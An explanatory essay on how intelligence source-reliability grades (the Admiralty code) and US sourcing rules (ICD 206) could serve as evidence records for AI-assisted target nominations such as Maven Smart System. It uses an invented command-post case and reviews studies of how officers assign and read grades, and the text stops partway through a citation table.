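# Intelligence sourcing and reliability grades as a model for evidence records on machine target nominations

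## Target nominations and what their reviewers are shown

A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to consider a specific person, object or place for attack. Military staffs have traditionally compiled nominations by hand from intelligence reports, and intelligence services have conventions for stating how good a report is. NATO forces use the Admiralty code, which grades a source separately from the information it supplies. US intelligence agencies follow two Intelligence Community Directives, ICD 206 on citing sources and ICD 203 on stating judgments. All of these conventions developed around one person writing a report and another reading it. Software now does much of the work between the two, combining many data feeds and proposing targets that a human reviewer accepts or rejects. A grade helps that reviewer only if the software keeps it attached to the evidence and displays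 them together.

An evidence item is one piece of information behind a nomination, such as a report, an intercept, an image detection or a database entry. In automated fusion, software combines several evidence items into one identification, track (the path of an object over time) or score.

### An invented nomination

Suppose a system nominates a building as a rocket unit's command post, based on five items of evidence. The case is invented, but the kinds of evidence are ordinary.

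| Item | Evidence item | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human source's report that the unit runs its operations from the building | Grade C3 |
| 2 | An intercept that places a commander's phone at the building | Grade B2 |
| 3 | A detection of a launcher vehicle near the building, in drone video | Detector score 0.87 |
| 4 | A database entry that lists the building as in military use | No date |
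| 5 | A partner service's report that the building is a command post | No sign that it repeats item 1 |

In an Admiralty grade, the letter rates the source and the number rates the information. C3 means a fairly reliable source and a possibly true report, and B2 is one step better on both. The 0.87 is a detector score, the number a recognition algorithm attaches to its output. It is a probability only if someone has calibrated it.

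The items also support different claims. The intercept places a phone in the building and the video places a launcher nearby, but a commander could have been visiting and the launcher could have been parked there. The claim that the building is a command post comes from the human source, the database entry if it is still accurate, and the partner's report, which adds no evidence because it repeats the human source's report.

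### From sensor data to a nomination

The path to a target nomination starts with collection, such as a drone filming a street, an antenna picking up a phone's signal, or an officer writing up a conversation with an informant. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, lists drones, radar, satellites and text among the feeds that the Pentagon's Project Maven was meant to combine.

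The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model trained on many images searches the video and marks whatever resembles a class of object it has learned. For the invented nomination, it outputs a box around part of a frame, the label "launcher vehicle", a time, a position and the score of 0.87.

Such an output can lead quickly to an attack. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on a book about Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle there that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said all three were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm. On this account, the software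 correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was not evidence of who was inside.

Correlation means matching separate items that seem to concern the same thing, usually by place, time or identity. The phone's estimated position falls on the building, the launcher stood nearby, the database entry includes the building's identifier, and the two written reports give its address. A match can be wrong even if none of the items is false. If the phone's position is uncertain by a few hundred metres, it fits the other buildings on the block just as well.

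Fusion then combines the matched items into one result, using a statistical formula, a set of rules or a trained model, and the software may rank that result against others. The output is a nomination with a place, a label and often a number or a rank. The process can reach this point without anyone having looked at all five items together.

### From nomination to approval

In US doctrine, a "target nomination" comes when commanders pick targets from an existing list and put them forward for engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) calls the earlier proposal of a target a "target development nomination", and most of what follows concerns that step. Their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders may engage or otherwise act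 on. NATO's *AJP-3.9* has a wider definition, which covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation to that definition. Under the US definition, the evidence has to establish the target's function, which for the building means showing that a rocket unit uses it as a command post.

Any combatant command, military service or agency can submit a target development nomination to the joint force, the command that runs the operation. Staff give the proposed target a unique identifier and create an electronic target folder for it. They record its location and function, then add a physical description, what it does for the adversary, the parts it cannot work without, the expected effect of its loss, and the sources. The folder then goes through an independent check, and if it fails, it goes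 back to its developers with reasons.

Vetting is the intelligence check on the finished folder. The joint force always asks the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery) and the National Security Agency (intercepts) to vote, each within its own discipline, on whether the folder describes the target accurately. Sourcing is one of nine elements they review. An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain. An agency that lacks the expertise or intelligence to check the description abstains and must say why. Staff may not record a missing reply as an abstention; they must tell the commander who validates the target that the agency did not reply.

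The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate the procedure with a mock folder on a shipping company that fronts for a terrorist group. The imagery agency concurs in this example, but asks the developers to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on one graphic as a "Recreation Area" and to add it to the collateral damage considerations. That correction depends on an analyst having access to the image and time to study it. The Joint Chiefs allow ten working days for a routine reply and 48 hours for an expedited one, and recommend about 20 targets per session.

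Operations staff and lawyers handle validation, checking that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. An authorized officer, usually a general or admiral, validates it for planning. Subordinate commands then choose targets from the approved lists, a board merges and ranks their choices, and the joint force commander approves the resulting list. A further validation, for engagement, follows.

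A target's approval can lapse because commands limit how old the supporting intelligence may be. If the intelligence exceeds that limit, the target comes off the list until it passes vetting and validation again. An undated entry like item 4 cannot meet this requirement. Age matters because a database entry that was accurate when written can go on describing a building as military long after its use has changed. Al-Monitor (2026), citing media reports, noted that the targets US forces struck on the first day of their 2026 campaign against Iran included a school in a building that had earlier served as a military complex.

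The 2016 standards are fairly demanding about supporting intelligence. Developers must cite sources as ICD 206 prescribes and add to the folder any material that the main targeting database cannot hold, including drone video, so that the vetting agencies can examine it. The standards cover the quality of each source in less detail. The source entry in the mock folder consists of a report's serial number, originator and date. A separate field records the "reliability or degree of confidence" of a remark, combining two things that the Admiralty code rates separately. If the analyst does not pick a value, the database fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". Analysts can also add a remark on what they do not know about the target, but vetting does not require it.

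Vetting is unnecessary for units, personnel and equipment that are military by their nature, so the launcher vehicle could skip it but the building could not. Commanders may also forgo vetting altogether, although the Joint Chiefs advise against it. When the standards became public, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to their warning that careless target development can damage the United States and its allies strategically. For targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) ask for the same rigour but accept less detail. They count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, but they set no minimum grade or number of sources.

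### What Maven Smart System shows a reviewer

The best-documented system that proposes targets at scale is Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses it. She also said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, aimed to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to operations. Vetting is an intelligence function, but a platform used by operators can show nominations to people who did not collect the evidence and may never have dealt with its sources.

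The clearest figures on volume come from the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credits the system with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Manson, however, told Hendrix that the first day's figure need not be due to AI. Many of the targets may also have been on lists for years, so strike counts are a poor guide to how many new nominations anyone reviewed.

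The system's own throughput figures are higher. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing Manson, that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude. If fifty reviewers shared 5,000 nominations evenly over a twelve-hour day, each nomination would get about seven minutes. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. According to Manson, it had not named Maven at that time. Pentagon officials have since named it, and Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes them on its use in planning the 13,000 strikes.

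Accounts describe the output in similar general terms. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, relaying The Washington Post, describes suggested targets with precise coordinates, ranked by strategic importance. Tech Brew, a trade publication, describes a prioritized list that reaches a commander's desk, and the Arms Control Association adds that the system helps to choose weapons. None of these is a first-hand account of the screen. The closest is Manson's portrait of an army artillery targeter, which GZERO Media relates. He began as a sceptic but changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little indication of why the machine had flagged each target. Other targeters may work more slowly or have better displays.

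The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war, and Shabibi reports that the number of strikes its algorithms have aided in Iraq and Syria since late 2017 is still classified. CSIS says officials and contractors now share more than before, including video demonstrations, but a demonstration is a poor guide to what a targeter sees on a wartime shift. It is unclear from the accounts above whether a targeter can open the evidence behind an entry, whether source grades appear beside it, how the software produces its ranking, and how often it is wrong.

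### The same score on different evidence

In a list of the kind these accounts describe, the invented nomination would be a label, a set of coordinates and a rank, perhaps with a score. A second building might have the same label and score, but be supported by a dated photograph of antennas on the roof, a week of intercepts from three officers' phones, and a defector's account that two services checked separately. A reviewer would have good reason to treat the second building as the stronger case, but could not tell from the screen that its evidence was better. A high score can come from a few strong items, many weak ones, or one informant whom the software has counted twice.

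International humanitarian law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military (Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions). The evidence record lists each evidence item with its origin and quality, so a reviewer of the first building who had it could ask when someone last confirmed the database entry, where the partner service got its report, and how precise the phone's position was. From the score alone, he could not know that there was a database entry. A folder that meets the 2016 standards would at least name the sources, so in a deployed system the reviewer's ability to verify a target depends largely on whether he can get from the nomination to that folder in the minutes he has.

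## The Admiralty code for grading sources and information

In the evidence record for the invented nomination, the human source's report has the Admiralty grade C3 and the intercept has B2. The letter grades how far users can depend on the source (reliability), and the number grades how likely the particular piece of information is to be true (credibility). The grades help the reviewer only if their definitions are clear and he interprets them as the officers who assigned them intended.

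### From British naval intelligence to NATO doctrine

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the code during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who worked there, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. The US Army had adopted the code by the early 1950s. Under the Army's 1971 manual on combat intelligence, FM 30-5, staff judged a source mainly from experience, estimating how often its reports turned out to be true. The manual used "accuracy" for the number that graded the information. This meant the probability that the reported fact was true given everything else known, not how faithfully it had been passed on.

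NATO defined the grades in STANAG 2511, a 2003 standardization agreement on intelligence reports, and later in AJP-2.1, its 2016 doctrine on intelligence procedures. The top credibility grade is labeled "Confirmed by other sources" in STANAG 2511 and "Completely credible" in AJP-2.1. The US Army uses its own wording in FM 2-22.3, a manual for soldiers who collect intelligence from people.

Around 1970 the US Army was developing the Tactical Operations System to process battlefield reports by computer. The Army Research Institute studied the grades because they would be part of the system's input. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites a NATO letter of February 1970 with arguments for a numerical rating. The arguments were that numbers would work with future automated procedures and that readers would understand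 them equally well in any language. NATO kept the Admiralty code's combination of letters and numbers.

### The two scales

A post by Dragos on a research forum at George Mason University reproduces the definitions in STANAG 2511. The online encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* gives the Army's wording for the letters. The first table paraphrases both.

| Grade | Label | NATO, 2003 | US Army, FM 2-22.3 |
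|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; users can depend on it with confidence | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | Minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, which supports some confidence | Doubts; valid information in the past |
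| D | Not usually reliable | Past use, in which it proved unreliable more often than not | Significant doubts; valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Past use, in which it proved unworthy of any confidence | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; invalid information in the past |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use | Too little information to judge; may or may not be reliable |

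Both versions grade a source mainly on his record. The Army adds authenticity and competency, so a collector can mark down an honest source who does not understand what he is looking at. It describes the same record for C and D, which differ only in whether the collector has "doubts" or "significant doubts". NATO separates C from D more clearly, because a D source has been wrong more often than right, but it gives no such proportion for B and C. A source who has reported twice and been right both times could be graded B because he has been successful, or C because the staff have used him only occasionally.

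NATO's definitions for the number are as follows.

| Grade | Label | NATO, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee that the source is independent, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the information likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but a fresh report that does not conflict with the target's known behaviour |
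| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's reported or established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information outright, or conflicts markedly with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | A fresh report on a target about which nothing is known for comparison |

Most of the definitions concern how well a report fits what the staff already have, although the labels suggest a scale of probability from certain to unlikely. To give a 1 rather than a 2, the grader must be certain that the report has a different origin from another that agrees with it. A thin report can therefore get a 1 if it agrees with a single report of certainly separate origin, while a claim backed by a dozen good reports can get no higher than a 2 if the grader cannot guarantee a separate origin. Samet asked whether a 1 always implies greater accuracy than a 2, and these definitions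 do not ensure that it does.

A report can also be graded 1, "Confirmed", because separate sources agree, even if it is false. Two villagers who do not know each other might see antennas on a roof and officers going in and out, and both mistake a supply office for a command post. Their matching reports would earn a 1. Samet raised a harder case, in which a few sources support each other by reporting the same highly improbable thing. Under the NATO definitions, a grader could justify a 1, because the reports agree, or a 5, because they conflict with everything else known about the target. The newer label, "Completely credible", gives a reader even less reason to ask how the report was confirmed.

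### Why F and 6 are not the lowest grades

F and 6 come last in their lists, but neither means that the source or report is bad. An F source is new to the staff and may turn out to be excellent. A 6 means the staff have nothing to compare the report with, and NATO allows it only when no other grade is possible. Because neither grade means low quality, Samet left both out when he asked officers to rank grades or turn them into probabilities.

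His officers still treated F as a poor grade. In one task he told them that a source had an F and asked how likely its report was to carry each credibility grade. Excluding ten officers who gave every grade the same probability, they thought a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1. They had no basis for this, because the lack of a record is not evidence that a source is unreliable. Software that converted the six letters into six descending values would make the same mistake with every source graded F.

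A 6 also loses its meaning when it is the default value, as "Truth Cannot Be Judged" is in the US targeting database. A reviewer who sees that value cannot tell whether an analyst found nothing to compare the remark with or never looked.

### Judging the source and the information separately

NATO requires graders to assess a source's reliability and a report's credibility independently. In its example, two reports come from the same usually reliable source. One gets B2 because it is probably true, and the other gets B6 because nobody can judge whether it is true. The rule also allows A5 for a trusted source's claim that contradicts what the staff believe, and E1 for a discredited source's claim that others confirm.

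These mismatched grades show why two characters are useful, since a number that always matched the letter would add nothing. An A5 means that a reliable source disagrees with the accepted picture. The source may be mistaken or deceived, or the picture may be out of date. An analyst would want to look into any of these possibilities, and averaging the two characters would hide the disagreement.

The rule that the two grades be assigned independently makes sense as a method, with the letter based on the source's record and the number on comparison with other information, but less sense as a claim about probability. As Samet pointed out, when a reader knows nothing else about a report, the best estimate of its accuracy is the reliability of its source. Reliable sources should produce more true reports than unreliable ones, or the letter would be worthless. The letter and number will therefore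 tend to correlate even when graders follow the rule perfectly.

### Grading the human report and the intercept

Suppose the human source behind item 1 has reported four times in two years. Three reports held up, and the staff never managed to check the fourth. He has a record, which rules out F, and he has been right too often for D or E. He has reported too seldom to be called tried and trusted, which rules out A. B is arguable, but with so few reports, one of them unchecked, a cautious officer would choose C.

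To choose the number, the officer compares the report with what the staff already know. If they know nothing about where this unit puts its command posts, the correct grade is 6. If they know that it usually works from buildings in towns, the report does not conflict with its behaviour, and 3 fits. The database entry that lists the building as in military use gives some support, but it is undated and may have the same origin as the report, so it does not justify a 1. The officer might consider a 2 if there were more reporting of better quality, but he settles on C3.

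Item 2, the intercept of the commander's phone, is harder to grade because the source could be the phone, the network that carried its signal, or the antenna and software that worked out its position. Graders judge a technical source by its assessed capability, as they would judge a person by his record. If the equipment usually places phones correctly but sometimes picks the next building in a dense street, B is reasonable. If the same equipment has placed the phone at the same address on several earlier days, the reports are not independent, but the grader may still find them good enough for a 2.

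The B2 applies only to the phone's presence at the building, while the C3 applies to the claim that the building is a command post. If a fusion system gave the nomination the better of the two grades, it would attach a B2 to a claim that nobody had graded above C3.

### Cases that the definitions handle badly

Suppose the human source never entered the building and heard about the command post from a shopkeeper across the road. His C describes his own record, and the shopkeeper may have none. One officer might grade only the source, while another might use F because the claim came from a stranger. The NATO definitions do not settle this because they do not cover how a source learned what he reports. How he learned it matters a great deal to the reviewer. His report is better evidence if he saw a map table in the basement than if he is repeating gossip, yet either version could be graded C3.

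Under the independence rule, a known liar's report that other sources confirm is graded E1. The grade is correct but easy to misread. The 1 means that other sources support the claim, and the liar adds little to that support. The officers in Samet's study put the probability that an E1 report was true at about 0.75, but at 0.93 when the label was "Confirmed by other sources" with no letter. They thus rated the claim lower because it came from a liar, although the other sources would have been just as good without his report. A reviewer needs to see those other reports, because the E1 alone does not indicate how good they are.

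NATO's F covers a source the staff have never used. Once he has made a report, that F no longer fits, and if nobody can find out whether the report was right, the staff have no grounds for any other letter. The Army's F works better here because it covers any source about whom there is too little information. The two versions can therefore give the same person different letters, and a reader who sees only the letter would not know which version the grader used.

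Grades can also become misleading with age. If the rocket unit used the building in March and moved out in April, a B2 report from March was correct when the officer graded it and will still carry a B2 in June. The number describes the report at the time of grading, and neither character changes when the facts do. Old information can also lower the grades of new information. A June report that the building is empty conflicts with the established picture, so a grader following NATO's definitions could give it a 4, while another report that the unit is still there would fit the picture and get a 3 or better. Where staff do not clear out old entries, the code gives better grades to reports that match what they already believe.

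Planted information is the worst case. An enemy who wants the building attacked, perhaps to cause civilian deaths and an outcry, would write a report that fits what the staff expect. He would pass it through someone who had earned trust with true but unimportant reports, and might send it by two routes. A grader who followed every rule could give such a report a B2 or even a B1. Montagu himself helped run a deception of this kind in 1943, when British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse for the Germans to find. The code has no grade for suspected deception. A grader who suspects it can give the report a worse number, but the reader cannot tell whether a 4 means suspected deception or an ordinary conflict with earlier reports.

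The grade also has no character for relevance, although under the 1971 Army manual, evaluating a report meant judging its pertinence as well as its reliability and accuracy. The intercept in the invented nomination therefore has a better grade than the human source's report, even though the intercept is weaker evidence that the building is a command post.

### How officers assign the grades

The earliest evidence on grading in practice comes from a field exercise with the Tactical Operations System, which Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. According to Samet's summary of their results, fewer than half of the reports that went through the system carried a grade. Of the grades given, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74% of all grades, and A1 and B2 together made up 80%.

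Reliable sources tend to be right, so many matching pairs are to be expected, and the 87% does not prove that officers copied the letter into the number. The share of B2 grades is a bigger problem. If three out of four graded reports are B2, the grade barely helps a reader separate strong reports from weak ones. The reader also cannot know whether a B2 is a considered judgment or a habit. Officers may grade differently in war than in an exercise, since they may take more care when lives depend on a report but may also have less time.

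In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace gave officers on an intelligence course reports for which the school had a correct grade. According to Samet, the officers differed from the school's answer on the letter about one time in seven, and on the number about half the time. This fits the definitions, because the letter depends on the source's record, while the number requires the grader to know what other information has come in and judge how well it agrees with the report. Baker and Mace also gave the officers a flow diagram of simple questions to lead them to the right grade, but it did not improve their grading.

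The Army Research Institute returned to the subject in 1978 with *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, in which Miron, Patten and Halpin found signs that graders use the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility, but not the other way round. If so, the letter is closer to an independent judgment than the number. In a grade of C3, for example, the grader may have chosen the 3 because it seemed to go with the C.

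### How officers read the grades

For his own study of readers, Samet tested 37 Army captains near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, in two sessions two weeks apart. Sixteen had never used the grades before the course, and the other 21 had a median of about a year's experience. Before reviewing the manual, they got 64% of the points on a short quiz about the wording of the scales. Experienced officers got 71%.

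He first asked the officers to choose between pairs of reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y. The reports otherwise differed only in their grades, such as A3 against C1, and in every pair one had the better letter and the other the better number. The officers chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one officer mostly preferred the better letter in both sessions.

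He then asked the officers to imagine, for each grade, a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and to estimate the chance that the attack would happen. Their average estimate was 0.96 for A1, 0.81 for B2, 0.60 for C3, 0.38 for A5 and 0.14 for E5. Each step to a worse number lowered the estimate by about 0.15, and each step to a worse letter lowered it by about 0.07. An average officer would therefore give the human source's C3 report a 60% chance of being true and the B2 intercept an 81% chance.

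The averages hide large differences between officers, which were clearest when Samet gave them a letter or a number alone.

| Letter alone | Average probability | Number alone | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 0.86 | 1, confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B, usually reliable | 0.73 | 2, probably true | 0.79 |
| C, fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3, possibly true | 0.61 |
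| D, not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4, doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E, unreliable | 0.18 | 5, improbable | 0.21 |

Estimates for "fairly reliable" ran from 0.40 to 0.80, as did those for "possibly true", so one officer read the 3 on item 1 as a 40% chance that the report was true and another as an 80% chance. At least one officer put even "confirmed by other sources" at only 0.70. The officers did agree on the order of the grades, and Samet found an average correlation of 0.89 between their rankings of the 25 combinations. Two officers would usually agree on which of two reports was better, but not on whether either was good enough to act on, which a target reviewer has to decide.

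The table may also explain why matching pairs are so common. The officers gave each letter nearly the same probability as the number in the same row, with no gap larger than 0.07, so to them B and 2 expressed about the same degree of belief. Twenty-seven of the 37 expected the letter and number to go together, so that a report with a C was most likely to have a 3. The other ten treated them as unrelated, as the manual required. When Samet asked directly, 24 said they could not make the two judgments independently.

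If anything, these results overstate how well the code works. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent, leaving the 37 who used the scales with some consistency. He also told the officers in the paired comparisons to assume that every grade was correct. In the field, graders' errors would add to the disagreements between readers. On the other hand, his officers saw grades without real reports attached, and readers who know the subject may differ less when they can see the content.

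Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu published two small experiments in 2023 that tested whether individual readers interpret the same grade consistently. The 57 intelligence analysts who took part across both experiments judged how likely a report was to be accurate from its grade alone, and judged some grades twice. Their two answers were closer together when the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they did not, as in A5 and E1. This suggests that people are least consistent in reading mismatched grades, which carry the most information.

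Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, tested this with more people and reached a different conclusion. They asked 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public to rate pieces of information, shown only as grades, on scales from 0 to 100. In both groups, people's second answers came closest to their first for partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1. The analysts were least consistent when the grades matched.

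The disagreement comes largely from how the researchers scored consistency. The 2023 score tended to count the same gap between two answers as a smaller error near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. The new score does roughly the reverse. When Kelly and colleagues applied it to the 2023 data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, because people place all three near the middle of the scale. The 2023 analysts were more consistent on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been chance. Researchers have not settled whether mismatched grades are harder to read.

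The 2025 experiments also cast doubt on Samet's finding that readers weigh the number about twice as heavily as the letter. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5, but the effect was small, and there was no such difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's officers may have relied on the number because they were judging a concrete claim, an attack on a camp, while the 2025 participants saw only a grade. A target reviewer also judges a concrete claim, so Samet's result may be the better guide to the reviewer's behaviour, though it is half a century old.

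The wording of the question also made a difference. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the source and rated A5 above E1. How likely they were to use a piece of information depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. Reviewers could therefore rank items differently if a display asked whether they trust an item rather than whether it is accurate, even with the same grades.

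Training seems to matter less than one might expect. Only 62% of the analysts said they knew the two scales, and members of the public read the grades in much the same way. A reviewer from an operations staff who has never graded a source would therefore probably read the letters and numbers about as well as an analyst does, and about as inconsistently.

### Criticisms, remedies and a defence

In 2019 the Canadian defence researchers Daniel Irwin and David Mandel drew many of these problems together, arguing that such grading schemes mask the grader's subjective judgment when they should guide it. A grade of C3 is one officer's opinion, though it looks like a measurement, and another officer may understand its terms differently. Irwin and Mandel recommended that evaluators state the probability that information is accurate as a number, that collectors and analysts work together on the evaluation,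 and that staff re-evaluate information as more arrives. They also drew up questions for analysts to ask themselves when evaluating a report. Re-evaluation would deal with the March report that still carries its B2 in June, and a conversation with the collector could reveal that the human source was repeating what a shopkeeper had said.

Samet had already proposed a number of this kind, a single probability that a report is true, to replace both characters. It would be based on everything known, including the source's record, and would remove the confusion over whether "possibly true" means 0.40 or 0.80. But he saw that someone would have to test the numbers, for example by checking whether about 70% of the reports given a probability of 0.70 turned out to be true. This is difficult for a nomination, because a strike may leave little to show whether the building was a command post. Of his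 37 officers, 21 wanted a single scale in place of the two, and 16 did not.

A reviewer could also mistake a single number for a different kind of score. In the invented nomination, he would see 0.60 for the human source's report next to the detector score of 0.87, and could easily take them for the same kind of number. Samet would have kept a separate reliability rating for each source, but for the people who manage collection. With C3 on the screen, the reviewer would at least know that somebody had judged a source and a report. A probability could appear beside the two characters instead of replacing them. For a new single scale, 18 of Samet's officers wanted words as well as numbers.

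Another proposal, a grid by Icard cited by Kelly and colleagues, has the evaluator class the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This would give suspected deception its own category and separate liars from people who make honest mistakes, which the letters A to E do not. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing the reliability and usefulness of such alternatives with those of the Admiralty code.

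Defenders of the Admiralty code can reply that it is valuable mainly because it makes an officer ask, before he passes a report on, whether the source has been right before and whether the report fits what is known. An officer who has to pick a letter and a number has at least had the chance to notice that a trusted source has sent an unlikely story. The experiments support part of this defence, since they show that the code conveys the rough quality of a report in two characters. Samet's officers largely agreed on which grades were better, and Kelly and colleagues found that higher grades strongly raised people's ratings on every measure and in both groups.

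The evidence that the code makes graders think is weaker. In the 1968 exercise most reports had no grade, and B2 accounted for three quarters of the grades that officers did assign. The flow diagram was meant to make graders work through the questions one at a time, but it did not bring their grades closer to the school's. More than 80% of Samet's officers blamed problems with the scales on the users rather than the scales themselves. Samet disagreed and attributed much of the trouble to the scales' qualitative wording. In either case, it would help to require a short reason with each grade, such as "three of four reports correct, did not see the building himself". A reader could then check the grade, and an officer who had not thought about it would find the reason hard to write.

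## Source citation and description under ICD 206

A short reason beside each Admiralty grade would let a reader check the grade. The rules for sourcing US intelligence analysis use written explanations and have no grading scale. They are in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), known as ICD 206, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts to identify each source behind a judgment, give readers the means to find it, and explain what might be wrong with it.

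ODNI issued the current ICD 206 to replace a 2007 version and apparently has not amended it since. The Federation of American Scientists' unofficial list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, notes amendments to many other directives but none to ICD 206, though it could have missed a minor change. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 206 in April 2026, under a notice that the agencies' policies were under review. The main addition since then is a December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial data, which also covers services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI official Jason Barrett called it the first of several updates that would be needed.

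### When a judgment needs a citation

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one each time they name a source in the text or a specific part of their analysis depends on a source. ODNI counts judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels among those parts. An analyst who wrote that the building in the invented nomination is a command post would cite the human source's report. He would cite the intercept if he added that the commander might only have been visiting, and the database entry if he lowered his confidence because the entry has no date.

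Analysts do not write source endnotes for material they read but did not rely on. They may list it separately, with a reason for each item, but not simply to show how widely they searched. This matters for software, which could easily attach every input it received to a nomination. A reviewer given 200 inputs would then have to work out which ones the result depended on.

Each endnote has nine elements: the originator, an unambiguous identifier, the title, the date, the page, a description of the source, and separate classification markings for the endnote, the information used and the whole document. The identifier is the most important because a reader needs it to retrieve the source. If the source's relevance would not be clear to a reader who opened it, the analyst has to explain it. For example, a report of a phone's coordinates means little to someone who does not know that the phone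 belongs to a commander.

Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. In the invented nomination, the partner service's report repeats the human source's report, so an analyst who knew this would cite only the human source. The rule does not help an analyst who does not know this, and he could not learn it from the partner's report.

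For the launcher, the most original usable source is the drone video, since the detection is a program's interpretation of it. The citation should therefore lead to the clip so that a reviewer can check it himself. The words "suitable for analysis" matter for the intercept because its most original material is a set of radio measurements that few readers could use. The database entry is the hardest to cite correctly. The analyst should cite the image or report that led someone to list the building as military. If the entry does not name that source, he can cite only the entry.

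### Source descriptors and summary statements

A source descriptor briefly describes the factors that affect the quality of one source. ODNI's definition includes accuracy, completeness, possible deception, age, technical details of collection, and the source's access, motives, bias and expertise. Analysts use a descriptor when such a factor bears on a particular judgment, or when the information is much older or newer than the document that contains it. *ICD 203*, ODNI's directive on stating judgments, includes these descriptors in its first standard for analysts.

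The descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, and otherwise in the endnote. When the text names a source directly, the descriptor should be beside the name. On a screen of target nominations, the equivalent would be a warning next to the claim, so the reviewer would not have to open another window to find it.

For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must indicate the change and give a reason. This rule leaves the description to the collector, who is best placed to write it because, unlike most analysts, the collector has met the informant or knows how the equipment works. The rule also creates a record when somebody alters the description. Admiralty grades include no such record, so if a later analyst raised the human source's report from C3 to B2, a reviewer could not distinguish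 the new grade from one that the collector had assigned. The rule's weakness is that analysts will also copy careless descriptors. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public information, unless it comes from an intelligence agency's open-source report.

A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. ODNI wants it to cover the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, the sources that matter most to the main judgments, and any that support or contradict each other. For the invented nomination, an analyst might write:

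"The claim that the building is a command post rests mainly on one human source who has not been inside. An undated database entry matches his account but may be out of date. The intercept and the drone detection place a commander's phone and a launcher in the area, but do not show what the building is for. The partner service's report may not be independent."

A source summary statement would help a reviewer more than any single descriptor, because it explains which items support the claim he has to judge. Software could not produce it by joining the five descriptors, since each deals mainly with one source and does not rank the items by their importance to the claim. A language model could draft it, but somebody would have to check the draft against the evidence. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them, and regards them as more important when a product is complex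 or has many sources. A nomination with five sources of different kinds is a good candidate on both counts.

### Citations for the human report and the database entry

The table gives citations for items 1 and 4, with invented details. The last column marks the fields that software could fill.

| Field | Item 1, human source's report | Item 4, database entry | Who can fill it |
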